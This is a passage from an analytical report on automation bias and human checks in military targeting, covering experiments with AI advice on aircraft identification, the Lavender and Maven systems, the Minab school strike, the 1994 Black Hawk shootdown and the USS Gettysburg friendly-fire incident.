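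Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, a person with the lowest score has a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rises to 25% as the score increases, then falls to 16% at the highest score. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this view, people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot know when to question it.

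The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether someone corrected a mistake on good advice or was misled by bad advice. If few changes are a sign of algorithm aversion, the theory also predicts the fewest changes among the least knowledgeable people, but the most knowledgeable people changed their answers least often. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little data near the top of the scale.

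Horowitz and Kahn examined judgment more directly in a smaller analysis of people who had done badly during practice. They looked at the occasions when AI advice led one of these people to change an answer for better or worse. Changes for the better rose from about 50% of the total among those with little background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

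On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Many therefore had reason to be unsure, and some of their deference to a supposedly well-tested adviser was sensible rather than a sign of bias.

### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption by giving the same exercise to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course, and 236 took part in return for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

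The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
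| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table's two sets of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different bases. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double when only rounds with wrong advice count. The model uses only those rounds, 870 across the two groups, and adjusts for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The model's 8.3% is the better measure of how often cadets followed wrong advice.

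The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice needs more caution because the scoring probably inflated it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin counted advice as followed only if a person changed an answer to match it. A cadet who had already answered correctly before the AI agreed had nothing to change, and was apparently counted as rejecting the advice. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft themselves.

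If so, the figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion. The similarity between cadets and civilians also means little, because neither group could have scored much above 50%. The same problem weakens the study's conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

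The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, although the cadets were much better at the task. Civilians who scored 52% in practice were close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick with their first answer. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Skill also affects the comparison in the opposite direction. Wrong advice can only spoil an answer that was right, and the cadets probably started with more right answers. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as it was during practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the civilians'. So the cadets probably did resist bad advice better, but the study can't establish whether that came from military training, knowledge of AI or skill at telling the aircraft apart.

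The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. Whether the adviser was human or AI, they changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when the survey described it as still in training. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in the two cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' result is encouraging, since a good operator should rely more on a system with a better record.

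The groups are also hard to compare because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that identifying an aircraft from a picture doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But under their own theory, a little more knowledge changes how far people rely on AI, so the gap could matter. The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

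The exercise could not detect errors of omission, because participants were always asked for an identification before they received any advice. Results for one type of error may not apply to the other. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and that two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

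The cadets also did not face the stress of combat. They had seven seconds to answer a survey question, but they knew that no missile was coming and that nobody would die if they answered wrong. Fear might make people stick to the machine's answer or to their own first impression, and the study cannot show which. The researchers want to repeat the exercise with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, whose age, experience and training differ from the cadets'.

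### Why people may catch fewer errors from a better machine

In both aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong. No armed force would knowingly field a system that inaccurate, so real operators see errors far less often than these volunteers did. Seeing fewer errors may make them worse at catching those that occur. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

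One reason is that checking an accurate machine rarely turns up a mistake. An operator who checks 100 labels will come across about five mistakes if 5% of the labels are wrong, but only about one if 1% are. A lower error rate gives the operator less reason to keep checking and less practice in recognising mistakes, and people tend to miss rare events. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers probably fixed the obvious ones first.

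The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect safety over 10,000 identifications. If the machine gets a share *e* of its identifications wrong and the operator catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of all identifications that are uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*).

| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 (1%) |
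| 2% | 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| 1% | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 (0.9%) |

When the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, it makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number that get past the operator falls only from 100 to 90. If the error rate falls only to 2% and the operator's catch rate drops as much as in the first case, more errors get through than before the improvement. More errors also get through if the 1% machine is fast enough for the unit to handle ten times as many targets, since the 90 errors become 900.

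Operators can also overturn correct labels. With the 1% machine, the operator catches ten errors and sees 9,900 correct labels. If the operator overturns more than ten of these, or one in 990, the checking creates more mistakes than it prevents.

In some jobs a person should leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches, during which the US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer flies more safely. Identifying targets is different because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Wrongly refusing to fire at a distant aircraft may only require a second look, while wrongly firing at one can kill its crew. But when a missile is seconds away, wrongly refusing to fire may be deadlier.

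Armed forces have no reason to prefer a less accurate machine. In the example, a machine with a 1% error rate and no human check lets through 100 errors, the same number as a machine with a 5% error rate and a diligent operator. But armed forces need to measure what share of the machine's errors their operators catch, because a developer's accuracy figure covers only the machine. They should measure that share again after each major upgrade, since operators may be catching a smaller share than before.

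### Lavender and Maven

Most field evidence on people who check a machine's targets now comes from software that helps staff choose what to attack. These programs present information or recommendations on a screen, and any attack uses a separate weapon, so they are not robotic military systems. The staff have the same job as a Patriot operator who confirms a label, but they may have more time and often work from stored intelligence instead of a live radar track.

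Israel has used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports said the people reviewing its recommendations had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept, as set out in the rules of engagement.

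The two accounts differ on the cause of the failure. If reviewers had only seconds to check a target, their approval was a formality. If commanders instead decided that a certain level of doubt was acceptable, a reviewer who approved an uncertain target may have been following the rules. The deaths would then result from policy, and training reviewers to be more sceptical would not prevent them. Records of how long reviewers took and what they decided, including how often they rejected recommendations, would help to settle the dispute, but neither account includes them.

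The American counterpart is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This reduction also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

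The war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has been Maven's largest test. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages more than one target every 90 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each target, because many work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its programmers intended, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

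Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September also raised the concern that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A later UN mission counted 157. More than 100 of the dead were children.

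The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, about ten years or more before the attack. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic problem as a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated.

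The evidence on AI's part in the strike is less direct. The Pentagon investigated the strike but did not release its findings. Lawmakers demanded their publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to wait until after the elections on 3 November. By early December there was still no sign of the report.

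The public knows about the findings mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), lists the causes as outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time and excessive trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts and says Bloomberg relied on officials involved in the review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

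It is well established that the missile hit a school beside a military base, and that the school had been separate from the base for years. Credible but second-hand evidence indicates that Maven recommended the site and that investigators blamed overreliance on AI. It is less certain whether a human made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had, but that was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

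The public evidence does not show whether automation bias caused the strike. A person using the same outdated record without any software could have chosen the same building. The answer depends on whether the people who approved the target had access to a recent image of the site and enough time to look at it. If they had only the outdated record, common-cause failure would be the better description, because one bad record would have caused both the software's error and their failure to catch it.

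The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting process and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program could help if it compares each target with recent images and flags any that have changed. But if it uses the same old records as the first, its results will probably match them, and the people who approve targets will have another reason not to check for themselves.

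## The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994: why extra checks may not add safety

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots identified the targets and fired themselves, and no robotic military system was involved. The case is still relevant to robotic weapons because the military had set up several checks to prevent such a mistake, and investigators recorded in detail how those checks failed.

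### From the first radar contact to the missiles

The helicopters and fighters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes each aircraft's role. Army Black Hawks carried officials to Kurdish towns. Air Force fighters searched the zone before other aircraft were supposed to enter it. The crew of an AWACS radar plane over Turkey had to control friendly aircraft, identify unknown ones and warn of threats.

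The Black Hawks entered the zone before the fighters that morning. They landed at Zakhu, near its edge, and then told the AWACS crew they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The fighters reported entering at 10:20. Two minutes later, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*, the lead pilot reported a slow, low-flying aircraft 40 miles away.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what happened next. The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, sent IFF queries and got no lasting friendly reply. An AWACS controller told him there was no radar contact at that position. When Wickson called again, a controller said he now had radar returns there, but did not say they might be friendly. Wickson flew past, decided the helicopters were Iraqi Hinds, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered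 "Tally two". Wickson announced the attack to the AWACS crew, and each pilot fired one missile.

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, these pilots had time. The officer directing the day's mission told GAO that they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone.

### Why the pilots took the helicopters for Iraqi

The fighter pilots did not expect to meet friendly helicopters. The daily flight order listed Black Hawk flights "as required", without times, because the Army's plans changed too often. A separate order barred friendly aircraft from the zone until the fighters had searched it. Commanders had made an exception for the helicopters' frequent trips to Zakhu, but Leveson and colleagues report that nobody had told the fighter pilots.

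The general in charge of the operation thought all the pilots knew the helicopters' schedules because the F-16 squadron he flew with knew them. That squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron's leader had made no such effort because his pilots stayed high.

The IFF results were confusing. The helicopters were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the zone, and the president of the Air Force board of inquiry concluded that this was why the fighters received no Mode 1 reply. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis that found Wickson's equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code, at the settings he described for some of his queries. The AWACS was receiving replies in both modes from the helicopters at the time.

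The encrypted Mode 4 results are harder to explain. Wickson's first query produced a friendly reply for about a second, and his later ones produced nothing. In an opinion reprinted in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the board's president, Major General James Andrus, listed possible reasons, including wrong settings, faulty equipment, mountains in the way, and garbling between two helicopters flying close together. Nobody has established which it was. The brief friendly reply was correct, but Wickson discounted it and told the board it was an equipment "anomaly".

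The only remaining check was for the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. Wickson told GAO that he looked for three or four seconds, and his wingman, who was farther away, for two or three. The board found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look like armed Hinds. The pilots' training pictures did not show these tanks, and Army photographers had taken the pictures from the ground.

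The wingman later said that "Tally two" meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought Wickson could reasonably have taken it as confirmation. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought Wickson had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters. Either way, the second look added very little, because both men had a brief view from above and the same belief about who was in the area, and the wingman had already heard his leader identify the helicopters.

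### Why nobody on the AWACS stopped them

The AWACS crew had been told about the helicopters and had evidence of them on their screens. According to the board, IFF replies from the Black Hawks began to appear about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies grew more frequent for three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the helicopters and fighters were too close together on the screens to tell apart. Andrus found no evidence that anyone noticed the replies or acted on them, which makes the crew's response neglectful.

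The crew were badly prepared. It was their first day working together, and their commander had flown only once in the previous three months. Leveson and colleagues report that they had done one of the two required simulator sessions, and that the session did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

By custom, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it, but the first controller kept control of helicopters even inside the zone because they rarely went far past the border. That controller did not look up the code word the Black Hawk pilots had given for Irbil, so he thought they were still near the edge. When mountains blocked their signals, the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the screen. Another officer had noticed the symbol drifting and sent an arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior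 director did not respond, and after 60 seconds the computer removed the arrow.

Two experienced instructors were also aboard to help the new crew. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap.

The last person who could have stepped in was the airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS who represented the commanders on the ground. The board's report said he had no authority to make decisions, but GAO found that he could have stopped the attack. A week earlier, another officer in the same job had called off F-15 pilots who were chasing an Iraqi aircraft, although they ignored him at first. This time the officer heard the pilots discussing the helicopters and began to consider whether the helicopters were part of an Iraqi trap. He testified that he did not expect the pilots to act so quickly. The pilots did not report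 the unknown aircraft to him as required, but the board thought they had reason to believe he was listening. Each side could therefore take the other's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. GAO cautioned that a direct call might not have changed the outcome.

Nobody seems to have known whose job it was to watch the helicopters. Wikipedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* quotes the senior director, Captain Jim Wang, telling investigators, "No one is responsible." The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Report Blames Human Error in Copter Tragedy* (1994) reports that the crew wrongly believed they had no duty to monitor helicopters or coordinate them with the fighters. These statements should be treated with some caution, because several officers faced possible prosecution and two refused to testify. Only Wang was court-martialed, and he was acquitted.

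### Was anyone to blame?

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote the best-known study of the accident, *Friendly Fire*. He had been a victim of friendly fire in Grenada. MIT Technology Review (2001) quotes his conclusion: "There weren't any bad guys; hence, no one to blame." Snook attributes much of the failure to "practical drift", in which people's habits slowly move away from the written rules. He also thought that too many people shared responsibility, and one section of the book is called "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy" (contents list, Barnes & Noble).

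Practical drift explains the handling of the helicopters well. Keeping them with one controller saved work and did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border. Leveson and colleagues reject another of Snook's explanations, that a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers and kept them from talking. They point out that the controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

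Drift explains the pilots' haste less well. After the incident a week earlier, the director of air operations had told the F-15 squadron's representative that the rules were clear and that the airborne officer had the final say. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said the fighter pilots all knew about it. The general in charge also blamed rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous kill, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The accident therefore happened partly because people ignored a check, and adding more checks would not necessarily have prevented that.

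### Sagan's argument

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, asked in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) whether more guards would make nuclear facilities safer. He argued that extra protection can backfire through common-cause failure (which he calls "common-mode error"), social shirking or overcompensation (taking more risks because of the protection). The design researcher Donald Norman gives everyday examples of each in a short essay, *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

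**Common-cause failure.** The DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and in one accident, damage there cut them all. In the Black Hawk case, the missing flight times probably weakened several checks at once. They left both pilots expecting no friendly helicopters, which affected how each saw the aircraft and perhaps how Wickson interpreted the IFF replies. Mountains hid the helicopters from the AWACS and may also have blocked their replies to the fighters.

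**Social shirking.** NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure. The resting instructors and the silent command officer appear to have been shirking, but the evidence is not conclusive. Some of the AWACS crew seem to have believed that the job was not theirs, which would also explain their inaction.

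**Overcompensation** means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. Norman's example is drivers who speed up because they have seat belts. There is little evidence that this happened in the Black Hawk case. Commanders let the helicopters enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, and the general believed, from his own trips aboard the helicopters, that the AWACS crew were watching over them. He may have accepted more risk for that reason, but no investigator established that he did.

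Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, made the related point that people are less likely to notice a failed part when a backup compensates for it, as summarised in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010). The wrong Mode 1 code is an example. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used it inside the zone and that nobody had corrected them. The check had been unreliable for some time, and uneventful flights had not revealed the problem.

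Helicopter pilots later testified that they had complained in October 1993 about fighters locking their radars onto them too often. They wanted to talk to the fighter pilots by radio, but commanders did not provide compatible radios until after the shootdown.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation by adding more and more guards to a simple security system. Common-cause failure made the system less secure. Social shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-cause failure. The simulation did not support Sagan's argument that overcompensation makes a system backfire, but overcompensation did push the system into a state where a common-cause failure could easily do harm.

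The simulation shows that two of Sagan's mechanisms can work as he described if Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions hold. It cannot establish how common they are among real guards, let alone missile battery operators.

### How much protection do extra checks give?

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of friendly aircraft, and any one of them can stop an attack. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

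Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three, such as a missing flight plan. That cause is present 1% of the time. The rest of the time, each check misses about 9.1% of friendly aircraft, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that all three miss is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%

This is about eleven times the rate for independent checks, although each check is exactly as good as before.

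| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fourth check barely helps, and no number of similar checks can bring the rate below 1%. Halving the share of misses that come from the common cause would cut the rate for three checks to about 0.6%.

Three checks are still much better than one in this example. Common-cause failure can leave a system worse off only if an added part brings a new danger. An extra guard who secretly helps the thieves would do that, as would an extra alarm that can shut down all the others.

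Social shirking makes two checkers worse than one only if it is severe. If one person working alone misses 10% of errors, and two people sharing the task each independently miss a proportion *m*, the pair miss *m*². They do worse than the lone checker only if *m*² is more than 0.1, so each would have to miss more than about 32% of errors, over three times the lone checker's rate.

The threshold is lower if the two also share a cause of error. If half of each person's misses come from the same cause, the pair does worse than one person working alone once each misses about 18%, which is less than twice the lone person's rate. Two officers reading the same faulty display might well miss that many.

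All this arithmetic assumes that one correct warning is enough to stop an attack, but in 1994 Wickson got a friendly reply and still fired. Armed forces therefore also need a rule for what to do when checks disagree. Letting any objection stop an attack protects friendly aircraft, but it also stops attacks on some real threats. If three independent checkers each wrongly object to 5% of real threats, at least one will object to about 14%. That was acceptable against slow helicopters that threatened nobody, but it may not be when a missile is seconds away.

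### Do two people catch more of a machine's errors than one?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had earlier found that students readily followed a faulty cockpit aid, tested this by comparing two-person crews with people working alone at a simulated flying task. The crews were about as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

A second person would help much more than this if the two missed events independently. If each missed 41% of unannounced events, as the aided students did in the 1999 experiment, both would miss only about 17%. For a pair to do no better than one person, either each member must become much less careful or both must tend to miss the same events.

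The experiment does not show whether crew members relied on each other, which would be social shirking, or were both misled by the same aid. Giving each person a separate duty might reduce shirking, but it would not help much if both still got their information from the same aid. The crews were also flying a simulator rather than identifying targets, so the result is a reason to test military crews but does not measure how they would perform.

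### When redundancy works

Defenders of redundancy have a good reply to Sagan. High-reliability theorists, among them Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous technology and concluded that overlapping duties can make them much more reliable. On this view, the Black Hawk case is evidence only against bad redundancy, because the checks depended on each other's information and nobody had a clear duty to track the helicopters.

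Bakx looked for examples of overlapping duties that work in a European Apache unit, whose attack helicopters each carry two pilots. She interviewed pilots and senior staff, reviewed mission recordings and observed training. The two pilots backed each other up extensively, but she warned against trusting this blindly. They need similar training to take over from each other, and that similarity makes it harder for either to bring a fresh view. She described how crews cooperate but did not count how many errors the second pilot catches.

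The military's response to the shootdown fits the defenders' case fairly well, because many of the changes repaired existing checks instead of adding people. GAO lists these among the immediate ones:

- Flight planners put the helicopters' times in the daily flight order.
- Every aircraft had to have a successful Mode 4 check, confirmed by voice, before entering the zone.
- The helicopters carried radios that could reach the fighters.
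- Commanders defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more clearly and put one colonel in sole charge of the air component.

The radios gave fighter pilots a source of information that did not depend on the AWACS crew, and the Mode 4 test could expose a broken backup before anyone needed it. GAO did not assess how well the changes worked.

A military that wants a second check on an automated weapon's label should therefore choose a source that can be right when the first is wrong. A call to the pilot is better than a second officer at the same screen. That officer may still notice something a tired colleague has missed, but cannot see an aircraft that the shared display leaves out. Backups that look separate may also fail together, as several did aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. Militaries have to measure how independent their checks are, and they must give someone the job of acting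 when the sources disagree.

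## The USS Gettysburg in 2024: several identification systems failing at once

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The ship's captain ordered the shots, but he and his crew relied on Aegis, the same automated air-defence system that the Vincennes had, to show them which aircraft were friendly. Most of the sources that should have supplied that information were faulty or degraded that night.

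The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. In the official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The Navy left faulty equipment out of this summary, although its investigators had found a lot of it.

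### The night of 21–22 December

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea about three days earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the group had planned ten days of joint training at sea, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two.

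On 21 December the group carried out its first strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg's officers had taken no part in planning them, and members of the ship's watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. According to the investigation's timeline, as reported by Air Force Times, the jets took off around 5 p.m. GMT. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m.

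The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

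The jets then received orders to return to the carrier. Around the same time, the Gettysburg's helicopter came in to land and a new shift took over in the ship's combat information center, where the crew track targets and control weapons. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back. Two Super Hornets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

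Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles. The first jet's crew assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

### What could have identified the jets

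Some of the most detailed claims about the equipment come from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* for Station HYPO in February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its investigation. He relied on unnamed people who knew about the events. The investigation confirmed some of what he wrote, including the IFF trouble and the radar gap during the helicopter landing. The table marks the claims that rest on his account.

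| Source | What it should have given the crew | Its state that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded friendly reply | Failing on and off for weeks; not working properly at the time of the shots |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Down for three hours that evening; position reports still unreliable |
| Cooperative engagement network | A separate identification, using data shared between ships and aircraft | Down (Eyer) |
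| Ship's SPY-1 radar | An unbroken track of each jet | Reduced coverage for the helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye early-warning aircraft | A second radar picture, from above | Radar fault |
| Electronic-warfare operator | Identification from the jet's radar emissions | Recognised one jet, but the report got stuck in the computer (Eyer) |
| People on the carrier | Knowledge that the jets were coming home | At least one said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist (Eyer) |

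Some of these failures may have shared a cause. Eyer reports that the Aegis program that handles IFF data tended to delay three types of message: encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports. If he is right, one program weakened three sources that looked separate to the crew. He also says that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would be a different fault but would look the same on the ship's screens.

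The software fault would also explain why a built-in safeguard failed. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before every launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. This check works without operator attention, but the reply has to pass through the ship's computers, and a delay there would defeat both the safeguard and the operator's display.

The helicopter landing apparently caused the crew to lose a correct identification of the jet. Eyer says that at least one operator had received a friendly reply from it earlier. The crew then shut down part of the radar, as they must to avoid harming the helicopter, and lost the track. When the radar picked up the jet again, somebody identified it as an incoming missile. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew had attached another aircraft's IFF reply to the airliner.

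### Why the crew thought their systems were working

The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Yet several sailors told them that IFF often failed on the Gettysburg. The display sometimes showed out-of-date replies, left out encrypted ones, or produced tracks that spiraled. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units, which affected tracking and identification.

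The crew did not properly report the faults up the chain of command, according to TWZ, and the strike group did little about the IFF failures it knew of. Eyer adds that the crew knew the cooperative engagement network was down and failed to report it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that after the change of shift, the new team was unaware of the IFF malfunction.

Eyer also blames the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which supplies ships with their combat software. NAVSEA decides which known faults its engineers must fix before delivery, and it does not tell crews about the rest. He considers this generally acceptable because the remaining faults are usually trivial. But he says NAVSEA rushed the Gettysburg's software, which had more serious faults, and had known about the problem with electronic-warfare reports since 2021. The Navy has confirmed that Aegis had software faults that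 put crews at risk, but not that it withheld information about them from the Gettysburg's crew.

Intermittent faults are also easy to forget. Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so a sailor could reasonably have thought the problem was over. An IFF failure is even harder to notice, because an unanswered query looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile or the ship's equipment is broken. The crew could have tested IFF by querying a jet they had already identified by other means, but equipment with an intermittent fault might have passed the test.

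Eyer says that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. That rule made a silent IFF failure more dangerous, because friendly aircraft that the system failed to identify became targets, as the Tornado had in 2003.

### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

The officers on the carrier were in effect on the loop, because they could overrule the cruiser. Under the Navy's "command by negation," a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless the strike group's admiral, or the battle watch captain standing in for the admiral, objects.

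At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Others called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear the calls.

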